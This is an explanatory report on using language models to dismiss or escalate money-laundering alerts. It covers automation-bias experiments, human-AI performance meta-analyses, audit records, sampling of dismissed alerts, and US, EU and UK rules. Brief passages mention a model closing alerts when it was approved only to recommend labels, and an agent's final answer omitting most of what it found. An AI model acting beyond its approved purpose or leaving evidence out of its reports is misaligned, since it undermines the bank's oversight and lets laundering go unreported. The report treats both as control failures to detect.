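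Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how far people defer to a chatbot. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

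These participants were not professionals, and the puzzles were designed to mislead. People who know the work seem to resist automation bias better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting this bias had used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and little reason to check the advice. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none.

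Weaker bias can still cause errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The harmful switches made up about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them more frequent, but it appeared to make the experts' estimates in those cases less accurate.

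### When a person and a model do better together

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one arrangement − average score of the other) / (standard deviation of the scores).

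People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks that, like alert sorting, involve choosing from fixed options (g = −0.27).

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments kept the screen layout and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

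Most of those systems predated current language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. In alert work, the model could gather the records and the investigator could judge them.

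It is unclear whether human reviewers or models are better at anti-money-laundering work. The bank experts in Ogbeide and colleagues' study did no better than chance on short customer descriptions. In Randall's *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (2026), the best of 14 models passed only 43% of the investigations in a new benchmark. These were different tests, so the results cannot be compared. To find out whether review is likely to raise or lower accuracy, a bank would have to test its own investigators and its model on the same alerts.

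### Loan officers who can overrule a model

Lending provides better evidence because repayments eventually show whether a loan was a good decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let a model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back because the model was rejecting too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The model is mainly a conventional statistical model, but language models analyse some of the material. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

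For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officers' terms with the calculated profit on the model's terms. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they increased it in 52% of cases. They added more value when they used information that the model lacked, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or the prospect of help from the borrower's family. They added less on complex applications, at busy times, in the half-hour before dinner and when they had personal ties to the borrower.

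The officers had approved 61% of these loans against a recommendation to refuse, so they were not simply following recommendations. But the data cover only approved loans, so they leave out any losses the officers avoided by refusing bad ones. The profit on the model's terms is also an estimate, since the company never lent on those terms.

Other experiments are more favourable to review. Chen and colleagues cite one by Costello, Down and Mehta, in which lenders with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced credit risk more. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a European savings bank, giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, in which loan evaluators improved on an already accurate algorithm by correcting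 a few of its mistakes. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

None of these experiments had compliance staff review a language model's labels on money-laundering alerts, and even in lending, most of the models were conventional. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that comes closer. It gives a randomly chosen group of bank loan officers an assistant built from general AI models and trained on the bank's past loans, and compares approval rates and loan performance. The intervention was due to end in September 2026.

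### Reasons that persuade without informing

Lu's evaluators did better when they could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation. They were better at choosing when to disagree with it, mainly when the factors seemed to contradict one another, though they did not disagree much more often. This suggests that a reviewer needs to see the model's reasons. However, a language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, which can persuade a reviewer even when the label is wrong.

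*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone, then saw an AI prediction and could change their answer. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask for them in a conversation. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and adding a language model to the conversation increased this over-reliance. The paper attributes the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand the system better than they do.

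In an experiment by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, 228 experienced evaluators screened entries to an innovation contest, some with a language model's recommendations to pass or reject. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the technology consultancy Okoone, evaluators who saw only the recommendations made decisions closer to those of a four-person expert panel. This improvement disappeared among evaluators who also saw written reasons. Both groups agreed with the model about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for evaluators who had not seen its recommendations. Reasons for rejection were especially persuasive and led evaluators to turn down more entries that the panel wanted to keep.

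These results fit with Lu's if explanations help more when they are easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An investigator can confirm in seconds that the café owner made five deposits of $9,500. Checking whether her deposits are "inconsistent with normal trading" takes much longer, because the investigator has to work out what normal trading would look like.

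### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and official documents. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that staff be able to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

Green cites evidence that people are bad at reviewing algorithms' outputs. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrule risk scores, typically for the worse, for example by detaining defendants recommended for release. Green also argues that the promise of review reassures policymakers and the public, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or reject. When such a system causes harm, the front-line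 worker who approved the decision gets the blame, even though managers and suppliers chose the system and set the working conditions.

Suppose a bank's managers consider a model too unreliable to dismiss money-laundering alerts by itself, so they have an investigator approve several hundred dismissals a day. If a launderer gets through, the record will show the investigator's name, although the managers set the workload.

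Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly does not apply equally in every setting. Lu's evaluators overruled an algorithm usefully, and the 2024 meta-analysis found clear gains where people outperformed the algorithm. Review can still give false reassurance when an institution relies on it without testing it. Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed form of review works, and obtain public approval before using either. The requirement for public approval is hard to apply to a private bank, but the bank's board could demand the same evidence.

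### Can better conditions repair the review?

General training offers reviewers limited protection against automation bias. Green cites evidence that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given correct ones.

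Case-specific warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was seriously wrong on three. To help them adjust their trust in the advice, half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable three other language models rated its advice on that case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A bank could do the same with alerts, although the warning fails if all the models make the same mistake.

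More time per case also helps, but it requires more staff hours. At ten minutes a file, approving all 10,000 labels takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one person, while reviewing the 1,240 escalations takes about 207. Cutting the time to one minute makes full approval feasible but leaves little chance to read the transactions. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. But people with unlimited time still followed about three quarters of the wrong answers they received, so more time alone does not ensure that people check.

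The bank can also hide the model's answer until the reviewer has made a judgement. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Some people still over-rely on the advice, though. He and colleagues' participants and the tumour experts all made a first judgement alone, and some still changed it to follow bad advice. The bank can record the first judgement and send any disagreement with the model to a second investigator. This loses most of the time the model would have saved, because someone has to work through each reviewed file without the model's answer.

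Planted test cases are files with known answers that the bank mixes into the ordinary work, including some that the model has wrongly dismissed. They are needed because the usual statistic, the share of labels that reviewers overrule, barely separates good reviewers from careless ones. A perfect reviewer of the 8,760 dismissals would overrule only 30, or 0.3%, and one who approved everything would overrule none. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate for errors of that kind is between about 67% and 89%.

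Planted cases also let the bank tell reviewers when they were wrong, which it can rarely do with real alerts. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% without feedback or payment. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, compared with 64% with the same incentives and no chatbot. The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear how much feedback alone would help.

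### Inconsistency that reviewers add

Human review can make a consistent model's decisions inconsistent. Suppose the model always escalates a certain kind of file, and seven in ten investigators would clear it. Two customers with identical files, seen by different investigators, will then get different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model instead labeled these files at random with even odds, two runs would disagree 50% of the time, so review by the same investigators would make outcomes slightly more consistent. Review improves consistency only where investigators agree with one another more often than repeated runs of the model do.

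Investigators who see the model's label first may agree with one another more often, but partly because they follow the model. If its label changes between runs, some of their decisions will change too. Discretion can also introduce bias. Green cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need access to the original records, because a model may leave out evidence that would change the decision, as most of the agents did in the Bybit tracing test. They also need the authority to change a label without a manager's permission, and a way to have the system paused when the same fault keeps appearing.

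Pay and targets can undo the benefits of human review. In Chen and colleagues' study, loan officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults when it assessed officers. Personal ties then did less harm and officers made better use of what they learned from applicants, but complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the job had become more demanding. Rewarding alert investigators for the number of files they close gives them a similar reason to accept the model's label.

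Rewarding good outcomes can also discourage people from looking closely. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, with access to an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But those whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that wants reviewers to notice such problems has to show them the evidence by default. It also has to show them some of the alerts that the model dismissed, because otherwise even a well-paid and attentive reviewer can't catch the ones it wrongly dismissed.

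## Records, testing and audit of automated decisions

A bank that wants investigators to review some of the alerts a model has dismissed must keep those alerts, along with the model's inputs and outputs. These records also help answer the objection that a language model may give the same alert different labels on different runs. When auditors review an investigator's decision, they read the file, judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, and check how the bank handles mistakes. They do not expect the investigator to repeat last year's decision in the same words. By that standard, a model's decision need not be repeatable word for word, as long as the bank can reconstruct it, test the system that made it, and correct errors.

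Reconstructing an automated decision mostly requires storing the right information. Testing is much harder, because the worst errors in handling alerts are rare and nobody complains about them.

### What a record must hold

Suppose the model dismissed the café owner's alert, and a year later the police charge her with money laundering. An examiner asks why the bank never reported her. By then the customer database shows her current details, compliance staff have rewritten the prompt, and the supplier has replaced the model. The bank can answer only if it kept copies from the day of the decision.

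| Item | What the bank keeps | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert, transactions and customer profile, exactly as they reached the model | Whether software cut off part of the file |
| Evidence retrieved | Each search, the documents it returned and their order | Whether the model had seen a relevant news story |
| Prompt | The full instructions, with the policy text and permitted labels | Whether later wording would have treated her differently |
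| Model version | The dated version, the temperature and other settings | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| Output | The label, the rationale, any probability and the threshold in force | How close the decision was |
| Reviewer's action | Who looked, what they saw, what they changed and when | Whether a person really judged the case |

An article in the National Law Review gives US banks a similar list, and adds tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software) and changes to the system. Tool calls matter because an agent's final answer may leave out most of what it found, as happened in the Bybit tracing test.

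Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, because prompts and logs contain private financial data, and a log entry reading "escalate" may reveal a suspicion that the bank must keep from the customer. The bank therefore has to restrict who can read the records, including at the supplier. It also has to stop staff from editing them, since an auditor can't rely on a record that someone may have changed after a complaint.

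### Replaying a record and rerunning the model

Replaying a record means checking its stored items without running the model again. The auditor can recompute whether the five deposits met the rule, compare the stored probability with the threshold, and confirm that "dismiss" closed the alert. Two auditors should reach the same result, whatever the model's temperature setting was.

Rerunning a decision means sending the stored input to the model again, which produces a new answer. If the record shows "dismiss" and the rerun gives "escalate", the record may still be accurate and the original decision reasonable. A single rerun is weak evidence either way. If 11 of 20 reruns escalate the file, the model was about as likely to escalate it as to dismiss it. If none do, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model escalates this file less than 14% of the time, so the dismissal was typical of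 the model, though it may still have been wrong.

Confusing the two can lead an auditor to a false finding. In the credit application described earlier, a model update changed the result from denial to referral. An auditor who only reran the application on the current version would conclude that the lender had broken its own policy, although the stored score shows that the lender had followed it.

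A bank that runs its own model with a fixed seed can sometimes make a rerun match the original exactly. This is a good way to test whether the record is complete, because a mismatch suggests that something affecting the answer wasn't recorded. A bank that rents a hosted model usually can't use this test.

### Why the written reasons may mislead

A model generates its rationale as text, just as it generates the label, so the rationale may not show why the model chose that label. An auditor may still take it as the explanation, since it is the easiest part of the record to read. The rationale cannot have influenced the label if it was generated afterwards, and even if it came first, factors it leaves out may also have influenced the label.

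In the experiments on prompts, adding an invented risk score or reordering the answers changed many of the models' verdicts. A rationale could describe the café owner's cash deposits correctly even if a risk score had determined the verdict. The auditor can test for this with a counterfactual check, like those in Torres and colleagues' system, by running the file again with the suspected cause changed.

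Because the model classifies inconsistently, this test takes more runs. Suppose the model escalates the file on 70% of runs. If the label changes once after the auditor removes the deposits, that proves very little, because it might have changed anyway. If the auditor runs each version of the file 20 times and gets 14 escalations with the deposits and five without them, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. If the counts are 14 and 13, the deposits probably made little difference, even if the rationale cites them prominently.

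Such a test shows that the label depends on the deposits, but not how the model used them. It covers only the facts the auditor thought to change.

### Sampling the dismissed alerts

In the earlier example, the model dismisses 8,760 alerts, of which 30 deserved a report. Suppose the bank picks 300 dismissals at random and has investigators examine them from scratch. On average they will find 300 × 30 / 8,760 ≈ 1 missed case. The chance that they find none is about

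(1 − 30/8,760)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of such samples of 300 contain no missed cases. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only a total of more than about 87 missed cases, nearly three times the true number. It doesn't prove that the model misses nothing, though a manager could easily take it that way. If the sample contains one missed case, simple scaling gives an estimate of 29 in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one to about 160.

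| Dismissals sampled | Missed cases found, on average | Chance of finding none | Hours at ten minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 71% | 17 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 36% | 50 |
| 870 | 3.0 | 5% | 145 |
| 3,000 | 10.3 | Under 0.01% | 500 |

A bank that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case needs to review about 870 dismissed files. To estimate the total number of missed cases to within half of its true value, it needs to review about 3,000, a third of all dismissals.

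These figures assume that investigators judge every file correctly. If they recognise only 80% of the missed cases, the chance that they find none in a sample of 300 rises to 44%. False alarms cause more trouble, because if investigators wrongly call 2% of the sound dismissals suspicious, the sample will produce about six false discoveries for every real one. A second investigator therefore has to confirm each discovery before the bank counts it as a model error.

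The bank can find more missed cases for the same effort by reviewing the alerts where they are more common. In the rerun example, the model labels about 400 of the dismissed alerts as if by coin toss, and these contain 12 of the 30 missed cases. If the bank drew all 300 files from this group, it would find nine on average instead of one. But it would never find the other 18, which are among the 8,360 alerts that the model dismisses on every run.

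Splitting the sample avoids this, provided the bank weights the results. With 150 files from each group, the bank would find on average 4.5 missed cases among the coin tosses and 0.3 among the consistent dismissals. Each missed case found represents 400/150, or about 2.7, in the first group and 8,360/150, or about 56, in the second. If the bank skipped the weights and applied the combined rate of 4.8 in 300 to all 8,760 files, it would estimate about 140 missed cases rather than 30.

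To find errors that the model repeats on every run, the bank needs evidence from outside the model, such as disagreement with another model. The three models in Huyut's sanctions test missed different people, so the cases on which they disagreed would have been a sensible place to look for errors. The bank might also reopen earlier dismissed cases involving any customer it later reports. It should still draw part of the sample at random, because targeted samples only reveal the kinds of error that someone thought to look for.

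### Testing a new version on old cases

Random sampling is a poor way to detect that a model has got worse. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so that the model misses 60 cases instead of 30. A sample of 300 dismissals would contain two missed cases on average. A sample of the same size from the old version would contain two or more 27% of the time, so the bank could hardly tell the versions apart.

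Old cases are much more informative. If the bank has kept 300 past alerts that deserved a report, the old version will miss about 30 of them and the new one about 60, a difference far too large to be chance. The bank can run this test because it has stored each file in the form a model would receive. But the archive holds only laundering the bank recognised, so a model can do well on it and still miss a new method. The test also becomes worthless if staff keep adjusting the prompt until it passes, so the bank should hold some cases back.

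The same archive can reveal unannounced changes. Suppose the bank reruns 1,000 old alerts every week and about 30 labels usually change through ordinary inconsistency. A week with 35 changes is unremarkable, but 75 suggests that the supplier or someone at the bank has altered something. The bank can tell the difference only if it has measured how many labels normally change.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

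US bank regulators have long asked for testing of this general kind. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The agencies expected banks to have their models validated, meaning tested by people independent of the developers, and to keep monitoring models in use. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and a 2021 statement covered models used in anti-money-laundering compliance.

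On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced both documents with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under this guidance, validators assess whether a model's design and assumptions are sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking its performance as customers and markets change. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators may instead compare the model with others or use measures of how it reaches its results. Internal auditors generally check whether this work is rigorous rather than repeating it.

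Validators usually can't find out whether a dismissed money-laundering alert involved actual laundering, so they have to rely on an investigator's second review, which has all the sampling problems described above.

But SR 26-2 does not cover language models, because a footnote excludes generative AI, along with agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also exclude rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In the café owner's case, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that ranked her alert, but not a language model that dismissed it, and probably not the simple rule that raised it. For anything excluded, the agencies expect a bank's own risk management practices to determine the controls.

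The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Nobody has settled how to validate newer AI. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes a spring 2026 OCC report that lists a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI.

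### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their normal business. US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, whether or not it exceeds human ability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) traces the term to an executive order and notes that the OCC prepared the framework with AI's help.

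The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that the framework is a resource for examiners and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework's risk tiers are examples rather than fixed classifications.

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy, has a high impact and is hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
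| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, while a person monitors it | Disposition of money-laundering alerts, AI-assisted underwriting |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors used to set the tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether its outputs can be explained, and where the system came from. The tiers depend less on a system's technical sophistication than on what it may do.

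Alert disposition seems to fit Tier 2 best when someone actually checks the model's decisions. A bank can reopen a wrongly dismissed alert, but only if it finds the error. If no one samples the dismissed alerts, an examiner could reasonably treat the model as riskier than the example suggests.

According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if the same request can produce different answers, or if updates and new prompts change the system's behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that the OCC encourages tests of whether a system behaves differently when it receives similar prompts. A single pass through a test set cannot measure this inconsistency, so validators have to run each case several times and report how many labels changed, as well as how many were right.

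The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that banks may set their limits according to a system's expected variability, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Since the framework sets no enforceable standards, each bank has to decide for itself how many changed labels or missed cases to tolerate.

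The OCC (2026) also suggests in the framework's opening summary that AI can help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently". This may well be true when a model that rarely changes its classification of the same case replaces investigators who often disagree.

According to the National Law Review article that lists what to preserve, one of the framework's testing methods is to have a language model judge another system's output. This would let a bank check all 8,760 dismissals cheaply. But such judges also change their verdicts, and they may miss the same errors as the model they are checking. They are more useful for choosing which files an investigator should open than for certifying that the other dismissals were correct.

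Records also help keep a system within its limits. Crowell & Moring report that examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An example would be a model that closes alerts when the bank approved it only to recommend labels. To detect this, the bank has to compare a log of what the model did with a written statement of what it was allowed to do.

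The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026), either alongside federal regulators or instead of them. Their umbrella group published its own guide in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

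### What examiners asked in 2026

Examiners had begun asking about AI well before the framework appeared. On 12 June CNA carried a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked whether a system could reach data beyond its authorised limits, who had authority to intervene, whether there was a "kill switch" to shut the system down, and what the bank would do if a supplier failed.

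By October the regulators' questions had shifted towards AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, says the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked banks of all sizes what limits they place on AI systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and whether the bank can clearly track and audit what an agent decided. In both months, the sources said the regulators were gathering information rather than telling banks what to do.

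Neither report mentions a question about how often a model changes its answer on the same case. A bank could therefore answer all the reported questions well without having measured this.

In April the agencies also announced that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June it was still only planned, and there is no public sign that it has appeared since. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. The request mentions agentic AI but mainly concerns cybersecurity and other technology risks rather than model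 validation.

### Can good records hide a bad process?

A bank could log every prompt and validate its model every year, and still keep dismissing alerts about the same money launderers. Examiners may not stop it, because they focus on a bank's process for handling alerts rather than on individual decisions, and a well-documented process impresses them. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that serious model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

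Examiners also have limited power to demand improvements. Their formal criticisms, called "matters requiring attention", are ones a bank must address. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue them only for an actual violation of banking-related law or for an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Crowell & Moring point out that a possible future violation alone is not enough. An examiner who finds a carefully documented but weak alert model may therefore only be able to raise concerns. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers.

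Records don't improve decisions by themselves, but without them a bank can correct only the individual errors it happens to find. Suppose a sample turns up one missed launderer, and further tests show that the model treats almost any amount of cash as normal for a café. With good records, the bank can search for every case the model dismissed that fits this pattern. It might find 120, with five more missed launderers among them. The bank can then change the prompt, rerun all 120 files and check that the change has not made decisions on other archived cases worse. Legal 500 describes a similar sequence in the OCC's framework for errors that harm customers, in which the bank identifies everyone affected, assesses the harm to each and has someone independent verify that the work is complete.

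Whether a bank does this depends partly on what it commits to in advance. For example, it could commit to stop using the model to dismiss alerts if a random sample of 870 dismissals contains eight or more confirmed missed cases, and to resume only when someone has fixed the problem. If the model missed 30 cases in all, only about one sample in a hundred would trigger this rule by chance, compared with about two in three if it missed 90.

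Someone also has to enforce the rule when managers would rather keep the shorter queue. The agencies call this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge" in SR 26-2 and expect the people who provide it to have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to bring about changes.

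## Anti-money-laundering rules and practice

US law makes banks responsible for finding and reporting suspicious activity but largely lets them choose whether a person or a program does the work. From July 2027, European Union law will require human involvement in some decisions about customers, but not in dismissing alerts. How much a bank automates therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the authorities punish and how likely they are to discover them.

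### The duty to monitor and report

The main US law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act. It requires banks to report suspicious transactions that add up to at least $5,000, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which settled a case against Bank of America. A bank must report such transactions if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds, are meant to avoid a reporting requirement, or have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation that the bank can find after examining the facts.

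The café owner's five deposits come to $47,500, well above the minimum, so the bank must report them if it has reason to suspect that she was avoiding the $10,000 limit.

Under the "has reason to suspect" standard, a bank can break the law even if no employee suspected anything. If a model dismissed a file containing plain signs of laundering, the bank probably couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had read the file.

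The bank must also have internal controls, train its staff, arrange independent tests and put at least one person in charge of day-to-day compliance. None of these duties requires a person to judge each alert. The OCC's new framework for examiners treats alert disposition as a high-risk use of AI but doesn't add that requirement. A US bank can therefore let a model dismiss alerts by itself, provided that its programme as a whole still finds and reports suspicious activity.

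FinCEN can fine a bank for "willful" violations, which in civil cases include reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. A bank is therefore in a much worse legal position if its managers keep using a model they know misses a certain kind of launderer than if they tested the model and overlooked the flaw.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

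FinCEN has been encouraging banks to use AI. On 7 April 2026 it proposed a rule on what an anti-money-laundering programme must contain, replacing its withdrawn 2024 proposal. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, FinCEN's director would consider a bank's use of AI and other advanced tools when deciding whether to pursue or support a significant enforcement action. The wording quoted in Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) refers to innovative activities with "demonstrable outputs" that show the programme is effective, so merely buying an AI system would not be enough.

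JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that FinCEN also accepts that firms cannot detect every illicit transaction. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a firm with an established programme would face significant supervisory action only if it had significant or systemic problems carrying it out. Other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice so that it could review their enforcement actions.

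This approach should make some kinds of model error more dangerous to a bank than others. Suppose two models each miss 30 of the 300 alerts that deserve a report. The first misses cases of many kinds, while the second misses every case in which a launderer uses a cash business as a front. A bank could argue that the first model's errors are isolated, but the second model has a systemic gap.

The rule was not yet in force when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) appeared on 26 October. Comments had closed on 9 June, and in July the Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule for the banks it supervises. FinCEN wants the rule to take effect 12 months after it is finalized, so even a final rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027.

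### Where European law requires a person

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 deals with automated decisions directly. It applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows firms to make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, under three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained through the customer checks the regulation requires.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or decrease the checks on a customer.
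- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

Dismissing an alert is not among the decisions that Article 76's second condition reserves for human involvement. If the café owner banked in Lyon, a model could close her alert without anyone looking at it, as long as the checks on her stayed the same. A person would have to be involved in any decision to close her account or make those checks stricter. The article therefore protects customers from automated decisions about their accounts much more than it protects the public from missed laundering. General data protection law further limits automated decisions about people.

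Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". An employee who approves several hundred account closures a day formally intervenes in each one, but a bank would have a stronger case that the intervention is meaningful if its reviewers had caught errors planted to test them.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is responsible for guidelines on how firms monitor customers and their transactions. From 2028 it will also directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders, while national authorities supervise the rest.

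### International standards and two supervisors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). A bank's obligations come from national law, but under FATF standards, countries should require firms to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime. The standards do not specify whether a person or a program must form the suspicion. In a 2021 report on new technologies, the FATF encouraged their responsible use but warned that their results could be hard to explain.

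UK law requires a named person at the firm, the nominated officer, to consider each suspicion that staff pass on and decide whether it warrants a report to the National Crime Agency. An officer who fails to report despite having reasonable grounds for suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. A model can close an alert before anyone passes it to the officer, but it cannot take over the officer's decision. The FCA, which supervises banks' controls, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing rules.

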